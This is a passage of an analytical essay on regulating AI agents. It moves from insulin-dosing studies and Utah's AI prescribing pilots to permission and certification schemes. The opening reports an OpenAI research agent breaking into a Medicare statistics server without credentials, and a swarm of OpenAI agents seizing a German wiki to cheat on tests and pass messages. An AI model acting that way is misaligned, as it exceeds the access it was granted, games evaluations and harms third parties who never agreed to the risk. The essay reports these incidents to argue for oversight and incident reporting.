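In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body. It then found a way to make the Medicare statistics server carry out its instructions without an account or password. Documents later tabled in parliament show how slowly the news travelled, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

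| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the server | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |

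The damage seems to have been small. The agent read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file, and OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" but said the delay in reporting it was unacceptable (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company apologised.

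OpenAI took up to 54 of the 83 days to document the breach, and at least 29 more to tell anyone at the agency. Reporting deadlines mainly address the second delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit from January 2027. By waiting at least 29 days, OpenAI would have missed both states' deadlines.

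But neither law would necessarily have helped Services Australia. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so this breach probably wouldn't have qualified. The reports also go to state authorities rather than to the organisation whose system an agent has entered. And because the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that rarely checks its agents' past actions will have little to report. Anthropic, too, was slow to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

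Australia is considering broader rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review but has not released the findings behind them. One recommendation is to consider compulsory reporting, within a time limit, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government will also examine a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually make a company liable unless it can show that it took reasonable precautions, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone intended the harm. This would suit harm caused by agents, since often nobody will have intended what the agent did. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

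### People who never agreed to the risk

The wearer of an insulin system gets the benefit and bears most of the risk, although a driver with low glucose can injure someone else. Services Australia, by contrast, had not agreed to anything, gained nothing from OpenAI's research agent and could not stop it.

The same was true of the people who ran and used a German wiki. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents took over the site and used it as a base for cheating on tests. OpenAI said its agents had turned wiki sites into improvised message boards.

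Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. The company has since promised a framework for reporting cyberattacks by escaped agents (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026).

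These cases show why the reporting system that caught the battery fault would work poorly for agents. A pump wearer who has problems overnight can read the device's name off its case and call the manufacturer, but the owner of a damaged website may not know that an agent was responsible, let alone whose agent it was. The company that ran the agent owns the logs and may have good reasons not to report the damage.

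Road traffic may be a better model than medicine for this kind of harm, because drivers also put strangers at risk. Number plates let a victim identify the car, and compulsory insurance pays people who never agreed to the danger. Companies could attach an identifier to everything their agents send and carry insurance for the damage they cause. The harness would have to add the identifier, because the model could leave it out. Insurance would help the shop's overcharged customers but could do much less for people whose private records had leaked.

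## What happens when a language model is given the dosing or prescribing task?

Insulin controllers and AI agents differ both in how they work and in the jobs people give them, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters more. Some researchers have kept the job the same and changed the software by connecting language models to a simulated insulin pump. Utah has let AI systems handle prescriptions for real patients, a medical job with much less feedback than insulin dosing.

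### An agent at the pump

*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose models as insulin controllers in a simulator, without patients. The researchers built the simulator from published equations for how glucose responds to insulin, food and exercise, and included imitations of real sensors and pumps with their errors. It is not the simulator that the FDA accepted in place of animal trials.

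The test has 212 tasks, each simulating 72 hours for a person with an insulin pump and a glucose sensor. They come from 32 awkward scenarios, such as a meal cancelled after the person has taken insulin for it, an infusion site that leaks, or a sensor that drifts upwards. In the main test, nobody tells the agent about meals, exercise or faults.

Once an hour, the model receives the sensor readings, the pump's records, an estimate of insulin on board and its own notes about the person. It then chooses one action and gives a reason. Certain events, such as an alarm, can trigger an earlier decision up to six times a day. Besides changing the insulin, the model can order a finger-prick test, give fast-acting sugar or replace the infusion set. It therefore has more kinds of action available than an ordinary controller, though the full list would still fit on one page.

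The simulated pump checks every command from the model against its maximum dose, its minimum gap between doses and the state of the device, and rejects any command that fails. Li and colleagues do not describe a cap on insulin on board (the insulin still active from earlier doses), so a series of permitted doses could still add up to a dangerous amount.

The overall score runs from 0 to 100:

Score = 0.50 × time in range + 0.35 × hypoglycaemia subscore + 0.15 × variability subscore

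The range here is 72 to 144 mg/dL, much tighter than the usual 70 to 180. The hypoglycaemia subscore is 100 for someone whose glucose never drops below 70 mg/dL and zero for someone who spends 15% of the time below that level. The variability subscore falls from 100 to zero as the standard deviation of glucose rises from 18 to 108 mg/dL. All three subscores use the person's true glucose, which the agent never sees, so a faulty sensor can't make a bad result look good.

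| Controller | Decides every | Overall score | Time in range | Hypoglycaemia subscore | Variability subscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 minutes | 73.5 | 54.6 | 97.3 | 81.3 |
| OpenAPS | 15 minutes | 71.2 | 51.6 | 96.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 minutes | 70.6 | 49.1 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 minutes | 68.6 | 45.0 | 97.3 | 80.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 minutes | 67.2 | 43.6 | 96.7 | 76.9 |
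| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 minutes | 66.3 | 41.0 | 96.8 | 79.2 |

All five models did slightly better than OpenAPS, the open-source controller, at avoiding low glucose. If no run reached the 15% mark, the subscores work out to about 6 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL with Claude Opus 5.5 and 8 minutes with OpenAPS. The weakest model did almost as well on this measure as the strongest. But a model can do well on it just by giving too little insulin, which rarely causes a low. GLM 5.3 Flash kept people in range only 41% of the time.

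Opus 5.5 beat OpenAPS by 2.3 points, but that lead is fragile. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for it, and its size depends on how often OpenAPS decides. OpenAPS scored only 63.2 when it decided once an hour, as the agents did. Deciding every 15 minutes instead of every 30 raised its score by 2.8 points, more than the gap between it and Opus 5.5. Insulin controllers usually decide every five minutes, and OpenAPS might have caught up at that pace.

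The agent also had advantages unrelated to how well it reasons. Its instructions included the scoring rule, and it could give sugar, whereas OpenAPS only adjusts insulin. Giving sugar at night is easier in a simulation, because a real person would have to wake up to take it.

### One fault found, one fault missed

Li and colleagues don't report scores by type of scenario, but they describe three runs with Opus 5.5 in detail. In one, a nine-year-old girl misses breakfast after receiving insulin for it and then exercises, while her sensor reads too high. On the first morning, the sensor showed about 94 mg/dL. The agent ordered a finger-prick test, which read 50, and then gave her sugar. The next morning it cited the sensor's earlier error and ordered another test, which read 51 when the sensor showed about 91. On the third morning it cut her background insulin before her glucose began to fall.

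She spent 3.5% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 11% under OpenAPS, which had no second source of information about her glucose. In another run, a woman exercised for long periods without eating. The agent's notes listed unreported exercise as a possible cause of her falling glucose, and her glucose was too low for less than half as long as under OpenAPS.

In the third run, a teenage girl's infusion site leaked, so only 15% of her insulin reached her body, and her sensor sometimes read too high. After 13 hours the agent replaced the infusion set, which restored full delivery. The leak returned on the second and third days, but the agent did not replace the set again. It attributed the high glucose to unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept giving more insulin. Her glucose was in range 10.7% of the time, compared with 44.6% under OpenAPS.

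The pump's limits did not prevent this, because they restrict the size and spacing of doses, and the agent had misjudged the cause of the problem. The pump rejected only one of the agent's 60 dose requests over the three days. The girl also got a perfect hypoglycaemia subscore. The overall score has no term for ketoacidosis, a real danger for someone who receives so little insulin for so long.

An engineer could not trace this failure by repeating a calculation, as they could with an ordinary controller. The agent had found the right explanation on the first day but did not return to it when the same symptoms reappeared, and it's hard to think of a test that would have predicted that.

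The agent's notes help it over longer periods. In six simulated cases lasting a week, Opus 5.5 scored 71.1 when the researchers erased its notes every night and 74.4 when they kept them. The score rose to 78.7 when the agent also reviewed each day and wrote a plan for the next. No simulated patient had low glucose in any version. These results are encouraging, but the researchers ran each case only once per version. Keeping notes also complicates testing, because the agent behaves differently after a week of notes than it did at the start. Some insulin controllers also retune themselves, but they use a fixed calculation, whereas a mistaken note could affect later doses in ways nobody has worked out.

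### A fast controller with a slower agent

Deciding once an hour is slow for this job, but in two scenarios an agent that decided every 15 minutes had to process about four times as much text. Li and colleagues therefore also tried splitting the work. A simple rule-based controller, built around OpenAPS, adjusted background insulin every five minutes, while the agent kept its slower schedule and decided on larger doses, sugar and equipment repairs.

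They tried this on three simulated people, with these overall scores:

| Scenario | Controller alone | Agent alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly absorbed meals that overlap | 71.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |
| Insulin needs that fall after stress | 79.1 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| Eating again after an illness | 67.7 | 74.7 | 74.5 |

Nobody's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in any of these runs. The combination did best in two of the three cases and tied with the agent alone in the third. Three people are far too few to establish how well the design works, but there is good reason to expect it to help, because the fast controller makes the frequent small corrections that need only rules and arithmetic, and the agent is left to work out what is causing the problem.

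The agent seems to contribute most when someone tells it what is going on. When it also received meal details and written descriptions of events, its hourly score rose from 55 to 98 with a leaking infusion site and from 82 to 98 with exercise. Without that information, increasing its decisions from one every two hours to one every 15 minutes added only 10.5 points in the leak case and 3.7 in the exercise case. An ordinary controller has no input for a message such as "I'm skipping lunch to go cycling". As with meal announcements in a hybrid closed loop, the person supplies facts that no sensor could provide in time. These figures come from one run for each setting, and they don't show what would happen if the person's description were wrong.

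Pairing the agent with the controller could also provide a fallback, since the controller can continue by itself if the model stops responding. But in these tests the agent could override the controller by setting a temporary background rate, which applied until it expired or the agent cancelled it. A more cautious design would give the controller priority and let the agent change the controller's settings only within fixed bounds.

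The online shop could manage its stock the same way. An ordinary program would reorder an item whenever fewer than 50 were left. Once a day, an agent would read the suppliers' emails and could move that threshold anywhere between 30 and 100. If the agent misread an email about a holiday closure, the shop might run short or hold too much stock for a while, but the agent could not order thousands of extra items.

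### Teaching a language model to copy a controller

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes LLM-T1D, a system that uses small language models trained only for dosing. It aims to be a controller that can explain its doses in plain words.

Sarkar first used reinforcement learning to train a controller that dosed without meal announcements. The controller received up to 1,000 points at each step for safe glucose and lost 15,000 if glucose fell to 39 mg/dL or below. Software then turned a large set of its decisions into text, with the person's glucose, trend and insulin on board as the question and the dose as the answer. Finally, Sarkar trained two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to give the same answers with a written reason. Researchers call this distillation, because one model learns to reproduce what another does.

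The language model has no direct access to the pump. Ordinary code checks every dose, reduces any that would push insulin on board above a cap, and blocks everything except background insulin when glucose is somewhat low and falling fast. Another program compares the dose with the model's explanation. If the model orders a large dose while its explanation describes rapidly falling glucose, the system discards the dose, returns to a preset background rate and alerts a person. As designed, these limits are tighter than DiabAgent's.

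Sarkar reports results for ten simulated adults and ten simulated adolescents in the UVA/Padova simulator. Severe failures are falls below 40 mg/dL or rises above 600:

| | Standard treatment, meals announced | Original controller | LLaMA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: time in range | 69.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% |
| Adults: severe failures | 0.35% | 2.79% | 1.60% |
| Adolescents: time in range | 70.2% | 63.7% | 64.3% |
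| Adolescents: severe failures | 0% | 4.93% | 1.48% |

Sarkar emphasises that the language model did better than the controller it learned from. But it did worse than standard treatment for adolescents on both measures, and severe failures among adults were more than four times as common as under standard treatment. If the percentages refer to simulated days, as seems likely, 1.6% is about six life-threatening days a year. Standard treatment had the advantage of knowing about meals in advance, but people who use the approved hybrid systems have that advantage too.

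Sarkar suggests that converting doses to text smooths out the original controller's extreme decisions. The safety checks are a simpler explanation, because the original controller apparently ran without them. The paper does not report how often the checks changed a dose, which would help settle the question. The caption to the results also describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites an earlier study by other researchers. It is unclear how many of the numbers come from new simulations, so they deserve less weight than DiabAgent's.

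The model's explanations need the same caution. Human reviewers approved more than 90% of them in 100 scenarios, so up to one in ten had something wrong. In one printed example, the model withholds insulin because glucose is falling. If the readings are listed in the same order as in a neighbouring example, glucose is actually rising, yet the reviewer called the explanation "outstanding". Sarkar rightly doesn't treat a good explanation as evidence of a safe dose.

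### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has a state office that can set aside a rule for one company for a limited period. In January 2026 it used this power to let Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the programme as the first state-approved one of its kind in the country.

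The system first verifies the patient's identity and existing prescription. It asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the treatment is working, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. It covers about 190 drugs, which exclude controlled substances, drugs that need routine laboratory tests, and injected drugs such as insulin.

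The pilot has stages, like an insulin trial. In the first stage, a physician has to approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Later, the system may send renewals directly, and physicians check them afterwards. The state originally let the company apply for the next stage after 250 renewals in total, but it now requires 250 in each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is much closer to the FDA's approach of asking for evidence on each group of users. But 250 is still a small number, because by the rule of three, 250 renewals without harm are compatible with a harm rate of up to 1.2%.

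The state published results for the first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives percentages that work out roughly like this for every 100 requests:

| What the AI did | What the reviewing physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Agreed | 19 |
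| Passed the case to a physician | Found this too cautious | 9 |

A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended one, which leaves about two requests in every 100 where neither did. State officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*).

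These are decent early results, but they measure agreement, not patient outcomes. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewing physician might not have known about it either. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Seven months in, every renewal still needed a physician's approval.

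### Ninety days without a reading

An insulin controller that gets a reading every five minutes receives nearly 26,000 readings in 90 days, while Doctronic's system may receive none. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that the system relies on pharmacy dispensing records and the patient's answers. Those records don't include kidney tests, blood pressure, or a new diagnosis that the patient fails to mention. The memorandum acknowledges that such information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones this pilot covers.

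The state makes up for the lack of feedback mainly by limiting the drug list. Reviewers removed many of the drugs for which a missed test result would be most dangerous. In May the state also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and has since removed it. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, regular physician visits and current laboratory results. For chlorthalidone, which can disturb the body's salt balance, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

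The memorandum fairly points out in the pilot's defence that people often renew prescriptions with equally little information. Pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from the dispensing record alone, and busy clinics approve requests without looking closely at recent tests. The memorandum also cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The same argument, that the status quo is dangerous, may have helped automated insulin delivery, and it has the same weakness here. Most of those deaths have nothing to do with slow renewals, and nobody has yet shown that the pilot prevents any.

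### What the physicians object to

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision that requires someone to check for side effects and interactions and to decide whether the dose is still right. A patient who keeps getting automatic renewals could stay on a poor treatment for years.

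The state refused the next day, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a physician was reviewing every decision. This argument answers the objection for the first stage but not for the later stages, which are the purpose of the pilot. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

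The dispute resembles the one over Sedasys, in which a profession also objected to software taking over its decisions. Patients can't renew their own prescriptions, so Doctronic's system makes a decision that belonged to a licensed professional. Financial interest may partly explain both objections, but the worry about missed side effects is reasonable either way.

Other critics have focused on responsibility. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warned that a company might substantially change an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. The state found that Doctronic's terms of service ruled out liability for malpractice and capped some damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees.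 It proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for these renewals. A licensed physician's name now goes on every prescription, and the companies must self-insure or buy insurance against harm caused by the AI.

### A new prescription for acne

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne and write a first prescription. It can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules exclude anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

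*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of review, in which a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made through the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state instead describes approval by two physicians at first, then weekly reviews, then monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, the system must never miss an exclusion and must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time, a threshold that Doctronic's first-round figure of 91% would not have met.

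The state also requires something close to a fallback mode. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and either one immediately returns the pilot to full physician review. The fallback works only if the company keeps enough physicians available.

If 500 patients were treated without harm, the true harm rate could still be 0.6%. That seems acceptable for acne creams, since the likely harm is irritated skin and the patient can stop using the cream. The same number of patients would be poor evidence for a heart drug. Utah appears to demand more evidence where errors are worse and harder to undo. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health's pilot, which renews psychiatric drugs, to reach more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

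The FDA's role is less clear. Utah's agreements set aside only state rules, and the state maintains that they don't interfere with the FDA's authority over medical software. This is Utah's interpretation, not an FDA ruling. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to obtain any federal permission it needs. If the FDA decided that such a system was a new type of medical device, the system would start in the highest-risk class.

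### The job and the software

The four systems meet different parts of the standard that insulin controllers met:

| Condition | DiabAgent | LLM-T1D | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow action space | Insulin, sugar, tests and pump repairs | Insulin only | Renew or pass on, for about 190 drugs | A few acne creams and gels |
| Continuous feedback | Glucose every five minutes | Glucose every five minutes | None between renewals | None between consultations |
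| Measurable outcome | True glucose, in simulation | Glucose, in simulation | Agreement with physicians | Agreement with physicians |
| Hard limits | Size and spacing of doses | Cap on insulin on board, block on extra insulin when glucose falls fast | Drug list and exclusions | Drug list and exclusions |
| Staged trials | Simulation only | Simulation only | Real patients, with a physician approving each renewal at first | Real patients, with physicians approving each prescription at first |
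| Fallback | The fast controller, where the two are paired | Preset background insulin | A physician | Full physician review |

DiabAgent suggests that the way the task is set up matters a great deal. Five very different models all kept simulated people out of hypoglycaemia about as well as a purpose-built controller when they had frequent readings, a short list of actions and a pump that blocked excessive doses. The choice of model also mattered, since time in range varied from 41% to 55%. The missed leak shows that a good average can hide a long and serious failure.

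Utah has kept the narrow action space and the stages but has few ways to correct an error once a patient leaves with the drug. For some drugs, it could restore part of the feedback cheaply. A patient on lisinopril could send a week of readings from a home blood-pressure cuff before each renewal, and the system could pass the case to a physician if the readings were too high or too low. Antidepressants have no equivalent measurement, so the system would still depend on the patient's own account.

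## What would authorising an AI agent on these terms look like?

The FDA authorised Control-IQ for named groups of users and named brands of insulin, not for calculating doses in general, and wanted new evidence before adding to either list. The equivalent for an AI agent would be permission to do one job with named tools. The same model could have several such permissions, but none would transfer automatically to a better model.

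Authorising jobs also avoids arguments over what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that "agent" has no standard definition in AI, and that OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise different properties. A rule about paying refunds would cover agents as well as ordinary programs that a rule about agents might miss.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user. They treat this as a choice, so a developer could set the same model with the same tools at any of five levels. For an agent that deals with refunds at the online shop, the levels might work like this:

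| Level | User's role | How a refund would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles the case and asks the agent for help, such as finding the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent share the work, and the employee can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the case but asks for the employee's advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the employee only when it is stuck or a refund needs sign-off |
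| 5 | Observer | The agent handles everything, and the employee can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates based on these levels. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and setting. A government agency, non-profit or company would issue it. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent never exceeds the stated level. The issuer would then run its own private tests. A new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate, though renewal could be quick after a minor change.

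To find an agent's level, a tester would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fell short of an agreed success rate, a person or another AI system would give it more help in each later round, and the level would depend on how much help it needed. One weakness is that an incompetent agent that fails alone could get the same level as a capable one that stops to ask because its developers designed it to. Feng and colleagues report no trial of the certificates or of this test.

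A certificate would also leave out much of what an insulin label contains. It would show how independently an agent works, but not what the agent is for or whether it is safe. One level 4 agent could have a refund limit of $100 and another a limit of $100,000. The "user" can be another AI agent, so a level 4 certificate wouldn't guarantee that a person approves anything.

### Permission below capability

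*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers grade what a system can do from C1 to C5, and what it may do from A1 to A5. At A1, a person calls on the agent for each small task, and at A2 it only gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other protection. At A4, people set the goal and constraints but don't supervise the steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

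The capability grade sets the maximum permission. Reviewers then lower the permission if they judge the risk unacceptable. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

ExxonMobil has applied this to two working systems. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job alone (C4), but the company holds it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Staff can check its repairs against a reliable record and reverse them. The second answers engineers' questions about oil-field operations. It could carry out tasks itself (C3), but the company lets it only advise (A2). Staff have no reliable record to check its advice against, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

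Unlike the certificates, this scheme is in use. Zheng and colleagues believe the two systems show that the scheme manages risk effectively, but they give no error rates and don't compare the two with systems approved in other ways. ExxonMobil also judges its own risks, and it relies on its existing questionnaires for the decisive step of determining whether a risk is acceptable.

### Permission that can shrink

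*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* deals with what happens after an agent gets permission. Even a genuine test result can stop applying when the model or the conditions change. The scheme therefore records the evidence for each permission and the conditions under which that evidence supports it. When those conditions no longer hold, software reduces the agent's authority. It can restore the authority later, but never above the ceiling the owner has set.

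Each change in authority also gets a new version number. A gateway rejects any action with an old number, so an order approved in the morning can't go through in the afternoon under a limit that no longer applies.

The scheme was tested on a trading agent with a simulated broker. The owner's ceiling was $30,000 an order, and the evidence at the start justified $10,000. When the test moved the market outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the software cut the maximum to $1,000 and withdrew permission to trade for real. The agent could then only propose practice orders for a person to approve. Its authority returned when the market moved back within those conditions. Under a more tolerant policy, the same evidence left the agent trading for real with a limit of $5,000. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, which was unrelated to the evidence, did not affect the agent's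 authority.

These tests show that the software followed its rules, but not that it would detect a real market disruption in time, because it was told as part of the test that conditions had changed. The software also responds only to dependencies that somebody has listed. The tests did not cover reducing an agent's authority because it was behaving oddly, or cases where several agents' permitted actions are harmful in combination.

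### An agent that pays refunds

How much evidence is enough depends on the job, and none of these three schemes settles it. Suppose the online shop gets 60 claims a day from customers whose parcels arrived late or not at all, and that 40 of them deserve a refund, averaging $45. With illustrative numbers, a permission that covered the conditions insulin controllers had to meet might look like this:

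| Condition | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Refunds for late or lost parcels |
| Tools | Read the claim, the order and the courier's tracking record; pay a refund; pass the case to an employee |
| Hard limits | $100 a refund and $2,000 a day, enforced by the payment service; money goes only to the card that paid, up to the price of the order |
| Quality of inputs | The courier's record is right for at least 98% of the parcels the shop checks |
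| Knowledge of the system | A refund moves a known sum to one customer; the main unknown is how many people will learn to make false claims |
| Feedback | Every working morning, the shop compares refunds with the payment company's statement and the courier's record |
| Outcome measures | Fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong, and the agent pays at least 80% of valid claims within an hour |
| Trial stages | Old claims, then live claims with an employee approving each refund, then low caps, then full caps |
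| Fallback | The agent stops paying, and employees handle claims as they did before |
| Records | Every claim, tool result and payment, stored where the agent can't change them |
| Responsible person | The head of customer service, who can stop the agent and answers for its refunds |
| Expiry | A new model, tool, courier or refund policy sends the agent back to employee approval |

The agent can pay a claim or pass it to a person, but only a person can refuse one. A customer with a valid claim may therefore have to wait.

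The caps make it easy to work out the largest loss from wrong refunds. If a fault starts on a Friday morning and nobody checks the accounts until Monday, the agent has three days of refunds to get wrong:

$2,000 a day × 3 days = $6,000

A normal day's refunds come to 40 × $45, or $1,800, so the daily cap leaves little room. During a courier strike the agent would reach the cap early, and the employees would have to take over on one of their busiest days. A higher cap would avoid that but raise the possible loss. A cap on insulin on board involves the same trade-off.

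The morning check would catch duplicate payments and wrong amounts. It wouldn't catch a customer who lied about a parcel if the courier's record was also wrong, so employees would need to investigate a random sample of cases in full.

The 1% standard determines how long the trial has to be. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 300 refunds with none wrong to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%. The agent will probably make a few mistakes, and with three wrong refunds the shop would need about 775, which takes 20 days at 40 a day. The shop has to choose the number of refunds beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good would overstate the agent's accuracy. It should also have employees decide the same past claims without seeing the agent's answers, since their error rate might be 0.5% or 5%.

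This agent would be at about level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. On ExxonMobil's scale, reviewers could reasonably choose A3, because the caps limit the harm, or A4, because nobody approves each refund and the shop may not get the money back. The table entries describe the risk better than either grade. The shop could sensibly authorise the agent without an outside certificate, which might cost more than the $6,000 at stake.

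### An agent told to run the shop

Now suppose the owner tells an agent to "run the online shop". It would have to buy stock, set prices, advertise, answer customers and change the website. The owner can write something in every row, but most of the entries no longer do their job:

| Condition | Best available entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "Run the shop" | A way to tell when the agent has gone beyond its job |
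| Tools | Bank, suppliers, advertising, email, website code | A list short enough to restrict the agent |
| Hard limits | $5,000 a day in spending | A limit on harm that involves no spending |
| Quality of inputs | Error rates for bank and stock records | Error rates for emails and web pages |
| Knowledge of the system | Past sales | A tested model of how customers, suppliers and competitors react |
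| Feedback | Daily sales and bank balance | Early signs of lost trust or legal trouble |
| Outcome measures | Profit | An agreed measure that includes how the agent made the profit |
| Trial stages | A copy of the website, then the real shop | Enough comparable results |
| Fallback | The owner takes over | An owner who still knows what the agent has promised to whom |
| Records | The same as for refunds | Nothing |
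| Responsible person | The owner | Enough time and knowledge to check the agent's work |
| Expiry | A new model or tool | A list of outside changes that should end the permission |

An entry such as the spending cap can look complete and still fail to prevent a loss. If the agent mistakenly prices a $200 jacket at $2 and 500 people buy one overnight, the shop takes in $99,000 less than it meant to. The cap doesn't apply because the agent hasn't spent anything. A limit on price changes would prevent this particular loss, but someone has to anticipate it, along with any other losses the cap doesn't cover.

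The other serious gap is the trial, because one owner could never collect enough results. The refund agent produces 40 comparable results a day, while the shop produces one annual profit, which also depends on the season and the economy. A company that hosts thousands of online shops could perhaps run a trial by giving the agent to 500 randomly chosen volunteers and comparing their profits, complaints and unpaid bills with those of 500 other volunteers. This would be expensive, but it would provide evidence about how the agent handles an open-ended job.

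The owner could also give separate permissions for refunds, reordering and price changes of up to 10%, and have an agent advise on the rest without acting. The shop would still have to test the agents together, because one might cut a price and another might respond to the jump in sales by ordering far too much stock, even if both stayed within their limits.

### Approval before release

A shop could write the refund permission itself, but much of the political argument is about whether governments should approve the underlying models. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use "approval regulation" to mean a system in which a company has to run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide what the company may do next. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes such a scheme for the most advanced AI, notes that the decision can cover developing a product as well as selling it.

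The main attraction of requiring approval before sale is that it gives companies an incentive to comply. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies treat fines as a budget item, but a company that can't sell without approval has a strong reason to follow the rules. Carpenter and Ezell add that a company with more products on the way also wants to keep the regulator's good opinion.

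Carpenter and Ezell doubt, however, that the FDA's method would transfer easily. It works best when the regulator can identify the product, knows roughly what could go wrong and can see the tests taking place. A drug is the same molecule in every pharmacy, but a business can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after approval. That business may also lack the information needed to test the result properly. Somebody could steal and use an unreleased model, whereas a rejected drug is fairly harmless on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell stress that these problems don't make approval impossible, and that better tests and experience with other AI rules could help.

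They also describe a weakness at the FDA. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies when the agency approved their drugs in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. A plan to release an agent on modest evidence and study it afterwards needs someone to enforce the follow-up studies.

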